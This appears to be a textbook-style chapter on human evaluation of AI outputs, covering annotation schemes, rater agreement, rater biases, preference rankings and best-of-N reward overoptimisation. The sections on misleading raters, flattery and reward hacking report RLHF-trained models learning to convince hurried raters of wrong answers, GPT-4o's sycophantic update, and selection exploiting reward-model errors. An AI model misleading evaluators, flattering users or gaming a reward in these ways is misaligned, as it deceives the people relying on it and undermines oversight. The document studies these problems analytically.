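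The overall score lets the annotator allow for things that a sum of penalties handles badly, such as one mistake that affects two words, or a text that has more errors only because it is longer. In tests of ESA, the overall scores matched an earlier set of expert annotations better than sums of the same annotators' marks did. A typical ESA annotator took 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM. In the yearly translation contest reported in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated.

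### From votes to a ranking

Averaging ratings or error points is enough to rank systems. Votes need more care, because the share of comparisons that a system wins depends on its opponents. Suppose chatbot A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, and B beats C in 75%. Chatbot D has been compared only with C and wins 70% of the time. If each of these pairs is compared equally often, D has the highest share of wins at 70%, ahead of A at 60% and B at 57.5%.

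Bradley–Terry scores take the strength of opponents into account. With C's score set to 0, A scores 1.50, B 1.10 and D 0.85, so D drops to third. Leaderboards often multiply these scores by about 174 to convert them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who pick between responses at random will still agree half the time. *Chance-corrected agreement* measures how far raters exceed the agreement that chance would produce:

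$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two raters check 100 responses for factual errors. Both pass 90 of them, both flag 2, and each flags 4 that the other passes, so they agree on 92%. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar measure, assumes each rater flags 6% at random. They would then agree on $0.94^2+0.06^2=88.7\%$, and kappa is $(0.92-0.887)/(1-0.887)=0.29$. Gwet's AC1 puts chance agreement at $2\times0.06\times0.94=11.3\%$, so AC1 is 0.91.

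Kappa is low because the raters seldom flag the same response, and AC1 is high because they nearly always agree that a response is fine. A reported agreement figure therefore means little without knowing which measure was used and how often raters gave each answer.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports how well crowdworkers agreed when they checked language-model responses for ten kinds of error. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to find, to 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are obvious.

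Raw agreement on preferences between two responses is often modest. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, more often than researchers and annotators did for HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) compared that dataset's labels with the choices of 50 people recruited online.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Corrected for 50% chance agreement |
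|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labelers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| HH-RLHF researchers with annotators | 63% | 0.26 |
| Wu's participants with HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 0.12 |

The comparisons used different people and different pairs of responses. Agreement falls when the responses are close in quality, so the table doesn't rank the groups by care or skill.

### Noise and taste

Raters can disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose one response in every pair is better and each rater independently identifies it with probability $a$. Two raters then agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, so agreement of 63% implies that each is right about 75% of the time. A majority of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time, so collecting more votes reduces the errors when disagreement comes from mistakes.

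More votes do not resolve a difference of taste. If 60% of readers like short answers and 40% like long ones, a thousand votes only measure the split more exactly. A single round of voting can't distinguish this from noise, because a 60–40 split also arises when every reader picks the short answer with a probability of 60%. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because readers with settled tastes would repeat their choices, while readers choosing at random with those odds would repeat them only 52% of the time.

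Kocmi and colleagues ran such a test by having annotators score the same translations again two months later. With ESA, the correlation between an annotator's old and new scores was 0.40, while the correlation between two groups of annotators was 0.48. Noise seems to be a larger problem in this task than settled differences of taste, because if taste caused most of the disagreement, annotators would have agreed with themselves much more than with others.

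Taste matters more when people ask for advice or recommendations. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other deliberately avoids them. Human annotators gave both kinds average scores between 4.3 and 5 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, the responses that met the user's needs averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

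A single label for "the better response" would be wrong for some users, however carefully the raters worked. Reward models that were not given the user's profile picked the response that suited the user at most 76% of the time, and that was in the easiest of three subject areas. Even this figure may overstate how well they can identify what suits a user, because the unsuitable responses were also slightly worse in general quality.

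Label noise can also do more harm than a reward model's accuracy suggests. When Wu trained reward models on preference data with a random 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the average gap between preferred and rejected responses had begun to shrink. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Real raters are most likely to err on close pairs, so experiments with random swaps probably understate the damage.

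Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal which labels are unreliable. In another experiment, Wu had 50 participants choose between two responses and then explain their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen a response about the planet Venus, was shown one that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as specific and accurate.

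The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation and some may have noticed a swap without saying so. The swaps came after the choices, so they don't show that the choices were wrong, but they are a good reason to distrust explanations that raters write afterwards.

### When majority preferences form a cycle

Even when every rater is perfectly consistent, there may be no set of scores for the outputs that fits their combined votes. For example, three people might rank three summaries of a report, of which A is the shortest, B the most thorough and C the liveliest.

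| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority. A score $s$ that matched all three would need

$$s_A>s_B>s_C>s_A,$$

which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these votes best are equal, so the model predicts an even split in every comparison, although no comparison had one.

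Each rater here is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. Because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the summary that sits out the first round of a knockout always wins. More votes from people with the same mix of tastes would not produce a majority favourite. A system could instead offer different summaries to different readers, or treat all three as equally good.

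### What people notice

People can recognise an output that is better than the reference. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred model outputs to the datasets' reference responses. Every such improvement would have counted as an error under a metric that measures distance from the reference.

Human judges can assess whether an output suits its context and purpose. The German sentence "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben" can mean that either you or they postponed the meeting again yesterday. Only the surrounding text shows which is meant, so MQM annotators work with the whole document. Similarly, a recipe can be correct and clearly written but useless to someone without an oven. A reward model's scores can reflect such facts only if its developers include them in the input and the training labels depend on them.

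An open question such as "Which is better?" also lets people object to a fault that nobody thought to list. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), none of the company's release tests measured the fault that emerged, excessive agreement with users. Such warnings are hard to act on because they are vague. As the AI newsletter Interconnects points out, odd models are common during development, and testers can doubt their own impressions.

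People can notice a fault without giving it enough weight. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 outputs and another group rate overall quality from 1 to 5. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the user's request lowered it much less. An overall rating can therefore hide the faults that matter most to someone who relies on the answer.

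### Confident errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how well people detect errors. They gave several 2023 language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative, and collected annotations for 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors and judged how assertive each text was. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

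Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones, so a confident tone hid errors from them. The researchers had a stake in the hypothesis they were testing, but they also had good reason to look closely, while the crowdworkers had a reason to hurry. Complicated language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers' error estimates.

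Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings, since better answers might also sound more assured. But a reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality, which could help explain why the reward models score direct answers above hedged ones.

A rater's general impression of a response can also distort their judgement of specific faults, even when they are asked about each fault separately. As an attention check, the researchers showed some responses next to the wrong prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither property depends on the prompt.

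### Wrong answers that convince hurried raters

If raters have predictable weaknesses, training a model to win their approval might teach it to exploit those weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to raise a reward that imitates human approval. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

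People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, though each passage was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people over ten minutes to read. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

| Task | Reward used in training | Before | After |
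|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of human judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of public votes between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed after training, but the story model's arguments became more consistent and its invented quotations more believable. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a rater wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

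A later critique weakens the conclusion about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the stories. Under those conditions, a model can do little to raise its reward except sound convincing.

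A repeat of the version based on public votes used the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original had shown no improvement. The repeat did not include the human judging, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, in which the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from the original team. The team argues that training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who lack time to check long sources. These are fair reasons to study such conditions but weaker reasons to call them standard practice, since a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would normally fix the data.

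The human results still show that people with little time can become worse at spotting errors when the outputs change. It remains uncertain how often ordinary training causes such a change. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the danger comes from rewarding approval when neither the model nor the judge can check the facts.

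*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims, became more frequent.

### Approval of flattery

The GPT-4o update shows how user approval can mislead even a company that runs many other tests. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its usual rewards. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

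OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their clicks, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' unease and released the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

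OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer who said that the standing instructions at launch also had unintended effects. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how much user feedback contributed, but much better evidence that developers may withdraw a model within days even though it passed a test of user approval.

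A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user feels about an answer when they first read it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy encouragement and regret the decision a month later, but the thumbs-up will stay in the data. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-down on a failed answer may be more informative than a thumbs-up on an agreeable one.

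### Length and style in public votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes cover a wide range of real requests, but Wen and colleagues note that such votes often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend as little as a minute on them. They also cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long or flattering, and in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse answers.

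A small preference for length can move a ranking noticeably. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and X writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons. X then wins

$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$$

of the votes, a lead of about 42 Elo points that reflects only length.

Statistical control adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{X beats Y})=\sigma\big(s_X-s_Y+\gamma\,\ell\big),$$

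where $\ell$ is +1 if X's answer is longer and −1 if Y's is. The voting data determine $\gamma$, the influence of length, along with the scores. In this example X wins 60% of the votes when its answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. The fit gives $\gamma=0.41$ and $s_X-s_Y=0$, so X's lead disappears. Further terms can cover headings, lists and bold type. Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment of this kind in 2024 and called it style control.

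If X's answers were always longer, the adjustment could not separate the effect of length from that of quality using these votes. It also removes part of a real advantage when the extra text is useful. It does not correct for flattery or false confidence unless someone can measure them in each answer. An adjusted ranking estimates how the models would compare at equal length and format, which may not be what a user choosing between them wants to know.

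### Expertise, time and assistance

One way to reduce raters' errors is to hire people who know the subject. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, professional translators ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but crowdworkers did not. However, Kocmi and colleagues estimate that expert annotation with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as a simple rating.

Experts also disagree about individual outputs. When two groups of trained annotators applied MQM to the same German translations, one marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage and the other 0.53. Their average scores across all passages still put 74 of 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order. For single passages, the rank correlation between the groups was only 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order.

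Averaging over many passages cancels much of the noise in human ratings, so a few ratings per passage can reliably show which system is better. Raters choosing among candidates for a single input have no other passages to average over, so a panel that ranks systems well may still need several votes on every candidate to pick the best one.

More time helps if raters use it to check their work. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second pass over annotations improved their quality, even though the annotators were experts. The second pass also helped when software had produced the first annotations. The students' slightly longer work on the misleading programs suggests that extra time is less useful when raters lack a good method.

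Other ways to help raters include splitting a task into smaller parts, generating tests and having a second model criticise the output. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies had tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

An assistant that defers to the rater adds little. When Wu put explicit social pressure on 13 language models to abandon a preference, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials. Newer models may yield less often, but it would be sensible to record the assistant's verdict before showing it the rater's.

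### In what sense people are the standard

Researchers usually check reward models and error formulas against human judgement. They also find faults in human judgement, usually by comparing it with the judgements of people working under better conditions, so the process is not entirely circular. The correct answers to the story questions, for example, came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Raters with three minutes and reward models trained on quick votes approximate that standard using less human time.

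Even careful human judgement is more reliable for some tasks than others. If someone wants a birthday poem, their considered preference determines which poem is best, and no outside evidence could prove them wrong. Whether a program sorts a list correctly is a matter of fact, so a test can show that even a unanimous panel of raters is wrong. Advice falls between these cases because its accuracy and its later effect on the person both matter, and the person can't fully assess either when choosing a response.

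Rating driving plans is also partly a factual question. In the van scene, more raters with the same forward view would have repeated the mistake of choosing the plan that cut in close. An overhead view would probably have changed some votes, and a simulation could measure the gap to the van directly. Raters would still need to judge whether a safe plan felt too abrupt to a passenger.

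## What happens when more candidates are searched

The best candidate in a larger pool is usually better. But a larger pool also has more candidates with inflated scores, and a selector that picks the highest-scoring candidate may pick one of those instead. Reward models and human raters both make errors, so whether a wider search helps depends on how those errors are distributed.

### Why the winner is overrated

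Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected error is zero for a candidate drawn at random, but the highest-scoring candidate usually came top partly because it was good and partly because its error was high. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

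Quality and error each have variance 1, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 1.77, so with 16 candidates the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Because their variances are equal, quality and error each account for half of that score, and the winner's expected true quality is 1.25.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality $Q$ and error $E$ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, a candidate with score $s$ has expected quality

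$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(E)}.$$

Increasing the error variance from 1 to 3 would raise the expected score of the winner among 16 candidates to 3.53 and lower its expected quality to 0.88.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Oracle's true quality | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
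| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

The table uses an error variance of 1. As the pool grows, the winner becomes more overrated and regret increases, but its true quality keeps rising. The selector closes 71% of the gap between a random choice and the oracle at every pool size above one. So an inflated winning score is not in itself a reason to stop searching. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that a proxy that ranks candidates in their true order causes no overoptimisation, however inflated its scores are.

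### Errors that make quality fall

True quality can stop rising when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. A very high score usually comes from high quality and a high error together when errors are Gaussian, but from an enormous error on a candidate of ordinary quality when they are heavy-tailed. As the pool grows, these ordinary candidates are selected more often, and the expected quality of the selected candidate falls back towards the average.

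*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the effect of optimising a proxy in reinforcement learning with a penalty on moving away from the original model. It proves that in many cases there is a proxy for which strong optimisation brings true quality back to its starting level. In other cases the proxy's errors are not severe enough to stop true quality from growing.

If the errors are independent of quality, best-of-N can't do worse on average than a random pick. Good and bad candidates then have the same chance of a large positive error, so a better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. Best-of-N can do worse than a random pick only if the large positive errors occur mostly on bad outputs. Gao and colleagues suggest a learned preference for length as one source of such errors, because the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

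Such errors can be very rare and still dominate a large pool. Here is a made-up model with three kinds of output:

| Kind of output | Share of outputs | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Defective | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 |

The scorer is wrong only about the defective outputs, so it orders about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The pool contains no defective output with probability $0.999^N$, and it contains only ordinary ones with probability $0.899^N$. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

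$$0.9\times0.999^N-0.4\times0.899^N.$$

This is 0.54 for a single draw and 0.81 for 16 candidates, and it peaks at 0.86 with 37. It falls to 0.33 with 1,000 candidates and to almost zero with 10,000. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model will perform on large pools. A test with a few hundred pairs would probably include no defective output.

### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

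Researchers often measure the strength of selection by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. Each selected output has one probability under best-of-N and another under the original model. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the selected outputs.

The usual formula follows from replacing each score by its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. If no two outputs tie, the percentiles of ordinary outputs are spread evenly, and the highest of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. That density is also the probability ratio. For the winner, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so

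$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}[\log(Nu^{N-1})]=\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms, this gives a divergence of 1.84 nats for $N=16$ and 5.91 nats for $N=1{,}000$. Drawing more than 60 times as many candidates only about triples it.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence for every prompt. The two can differ a lot when many of the candidates are identical. Suppose a model gives one of two answers, each with probability one half. With 16 candidates, selection returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time, which roughly doubles its probability. The true divergence is about $\log 2=0.69$, while the formula gives 1.84. Long outputs are rarely identical, so the formula is usually closer for them.

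The bound limits how far the outputs move, but a small shift towards the wrong outputs can do more harm than a large shift among harmless ones. A second limit comes from the probability ratio $Nu^{N-1}$, which never exceeds $N$, so best-of-N can make any output at most $N$ times as likely as before. In the example above, 16 candidates can raise the share of defective outputs from 0.1% to at most 1.6%.

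### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a very large number of human judgements, because the effects are small and have to be measured at many pool sizes. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and measured the gold scores of the selected responses.

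As the number of candidates grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the original model's average gold score to zero, the team fitted the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains erode. The slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. It falls to zero at twice that distance, $d=\alpha/\beta$, and beyond that selection makes the gold score worse than no selection. Doubling $d$ takes four times the divergence, so the score declines slowly as candidates are added. If quality peaked at $N=16$, for example, the gain would return to zero at about $N=4{,}200$.

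The team chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so new comparisons helped more than repeated training on the same ones.

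A stronger response generator did not make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from better responses and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large.

They also optimised the proxy by reinforcement learning, which produced a similar rise and fall but used far more divergence. The same divergence therefore does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

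Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy's errors on outputs unlike its training data, and only the milder loss in $\alpha$ to ordinary Gaussian noise. That interpretation fits the curve, but the experiment didn't isolate the two causes.

One of their examples also shows the limits of the gold model, which scored a wrong answer to a riddle above the right one. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" among 10 responses, a sentence about a tornado among 100, and a description of a pothole among 30,000. The proxy scores of these three responses were 0.23, 0.90 and 0.95, and their gold scores were 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55.

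The study measured how well one reward model predicts another. Both models came from the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old, so the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should not be carried over to current systems. The study's lasting contributions are its method and its finding that a fixed proxy can have a best pool size.

### Where quality peaks

Khalaf and colleagues call that point the *hacking threshold*. True quality is lower beyond the threshold than at it, although the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. In the example with defective outputs, the threshold is 37 candidates.

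In their main theorem, they conclude that as the selection parameter, such as $N$, increases, expected true quality either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, every output has a different proxy score, which can be converted to a percentile so that the original model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Second, increasing the selection parameter steadily shifts probability towards higher scores, in a precise sense called a strict monotone likelihood ratio. Third, true quality is bounded and never negative.

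Quality can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem does not imply that every imperfect proxy eventually does harm. The Gaussian example has an imperfect proxy but no hacking threshold.

The theorem as stated also covers too many cases. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs whose scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N returns a good output with probability

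$$(0.9^N-0.5^N)+(1-0.999^N),$$

which is 40% for one candidate, 61% for three, 5% for 50 and 63% for 1,000. All the assumptions hold, but quality rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. That is plausible for a proxy that works well up to some point and then fails, but a developer would have to check it. Otherwise, the first peak in a test may not be the best pool size.

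### Is best-of-N a good way to use an imperfect score?

Best-of-N may not make the best use of a reward model, even with a well-chosen pool size. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N with any other method that samples from the same model and uses the same scores. They assume that true and predicted rewards lie between 0 and a maximum $R$, and they measure the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ as the root mean squared difference between the two over the original model's outputs.

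The difficulty of a prompt also depends on how rarely the model produces good responses. Huang and colleagues measure this with *coverage*, $C$, which compares the model with a better system that selection is meant to match. $C$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the better system to its probability under the original model, averaged over the better system's responses. If 20% of the model's answers are correct and the better system returns only those, in the same proportions, $C$ is 5. Despite the name, a larger $C$ means good responses are harder to find.

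Once $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the regret against the better system is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good response, while the second grows with the opportunities for error. To see where the square root comes from, suppose the reward model overrates a share $p$ of outputs by an amount $e$. These outputs add $pe^2$ to the squared error. Best-of-N makes them at most $N$ times as likely, so the loss they cause is at most about $Npe$, as long as $Np$ is below 1. For a fixed squared error $\varepsilon^2$, this bound is largest when $p=1/N$, or roughly one overrated output per pool, where it equals $e=\varepsilon\sqrt N$.

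Balancing the two terms gives a regret proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a regret proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every $N$ there are cases in which best-of-N does no better than the $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter analysis would not remove the gap.

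Best-of-N does much better when the probability ratio is bounded for every response, not only on average. With a well-chosen $N$, its regret is then proportional to $\varepsilon$ up to a logarithmic factor. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers meet this condition when the better system returns correct answers in the same proportions as the model does, because every correct answer then has the same ratio.

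In experiments on tasks of this kind, they drew 20,000 answers per question from small language models and resampled them to simulate pools of different sizes. The table shows how selecting among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini changed accuracy, as a percentage lift over the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | School mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry exams | Advanced mathematics |
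|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | +3.3 ± 4.0 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +7.6 ± 6.1 | +15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +25.4 ± 6.1 | +41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +16.2 ± 6.4 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell as the pool grew, and with 8,192 candidates it was below that of a single answer. The three stronger reward models still improved accuracy at that size. The largest reward model was not the best on every task, so size alone is not a reliable guide. A more cautious selection method developed by Huang and colleagues prevented the loss on school mathematics with OASST, but many of its other differences from best-of-N were within statistical noise, as their theory would suggest for right-or-wrong answers.

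*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, replies that squared error is the wrong measure of a reward model's accuracy. Rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which candidate wins, and the comparisons that reward models learn from may not reflect any true numerical reward.

They instead measure the *pairwise error* $\eta$, which is the average disagreement between the reward model's ranking and the true ranking over random pairs of responses from the original model. A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie in only one of the two rankings counts as one half. They also replace expected quality with a win rate, the probability that the selected response beats a fresh one from the original model, counting ties as half.

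For independent draws and any better system whose responses the original model can also produce, they prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

$$N\eta\log(1/\eta)+\mathcal{E}_M,\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\eta)}.$$

The term $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of the better system's probability that exceeds $M$ times the original model's. It shrinks as $N$ grows, while the first term rises. There is also a proof that no method limited to sampling and scoring can guarantee a result better than the best balance of two such terms. Best-of-N with a well-tuned $N$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This lower bound assumes that no single response has positive probability, a reasonable idealisation for long texts.

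Sriraman and Block say their result does not formally contradict Huang and colleagues' earlier one. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare responses with very high true reward, and missing these can greatly reduce expected reward while hardly changing the win rate. The objection about scale does not settle which measure to use. Aminian and colleagues avoid the scale problem by converting both rewards to percentiles. But a response's percentile is the probability that it beats a newly sampled response, so the expected percentile is again a win rate.

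The disagreement therefore depends on whether the size of a difference in quality matters. A selector that returns a slightly better answer 95 times out of 100 and a dangerous one the other five has a win rate of 95%. Judging a selector by win rate may be acceptable for birthday poems, but not for medical advice, where expected quality is the better measure if someone can credibly estimate the harm. The two papers agree that a pool can be too large, but a developer can't use either to find the right $N$ without knowing something about the reward model's errors.

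### Searching images with several scorers

When selecting among generated images, one learned scorer can favor an image that another ranks lower. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many small steps, and if the procedure is fixed, the same starting noise always produces the same image. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) treated the starting noises as candidates in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. For each of 200 prompts, they searched about 96 images from the generator FLUX.1-dev and kept the highest-scoring one.

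Three of the selectors were learned scorers. One predicts how people rate an image's visual appeal without using the prompt, CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts more general human preferences. A fourth selector averaged each candidate's rank under all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model not used in the selection, then graded each chosen image from 0 to 100 on five criteria.

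| Selected by | Visual appeal | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Visual appeal | **6.38** | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | **0.82** | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | **1.58** | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | **88.18** |

Each scorer gave its highest marks to the images it had selected. Translation metrics also overrate their own selections, and searching over more driving plans carries the same risk. Selecting for visual appeal slightly reduced how well the images matched the prompt, and selecting for prompt match reduced visual appeal. Gemini's grade still rose under every selector, so at this pool size the search was overoptimising individual aspects of quality without making the images worse overall. However, Gemini is also a learned scorer, and no people rated these images.

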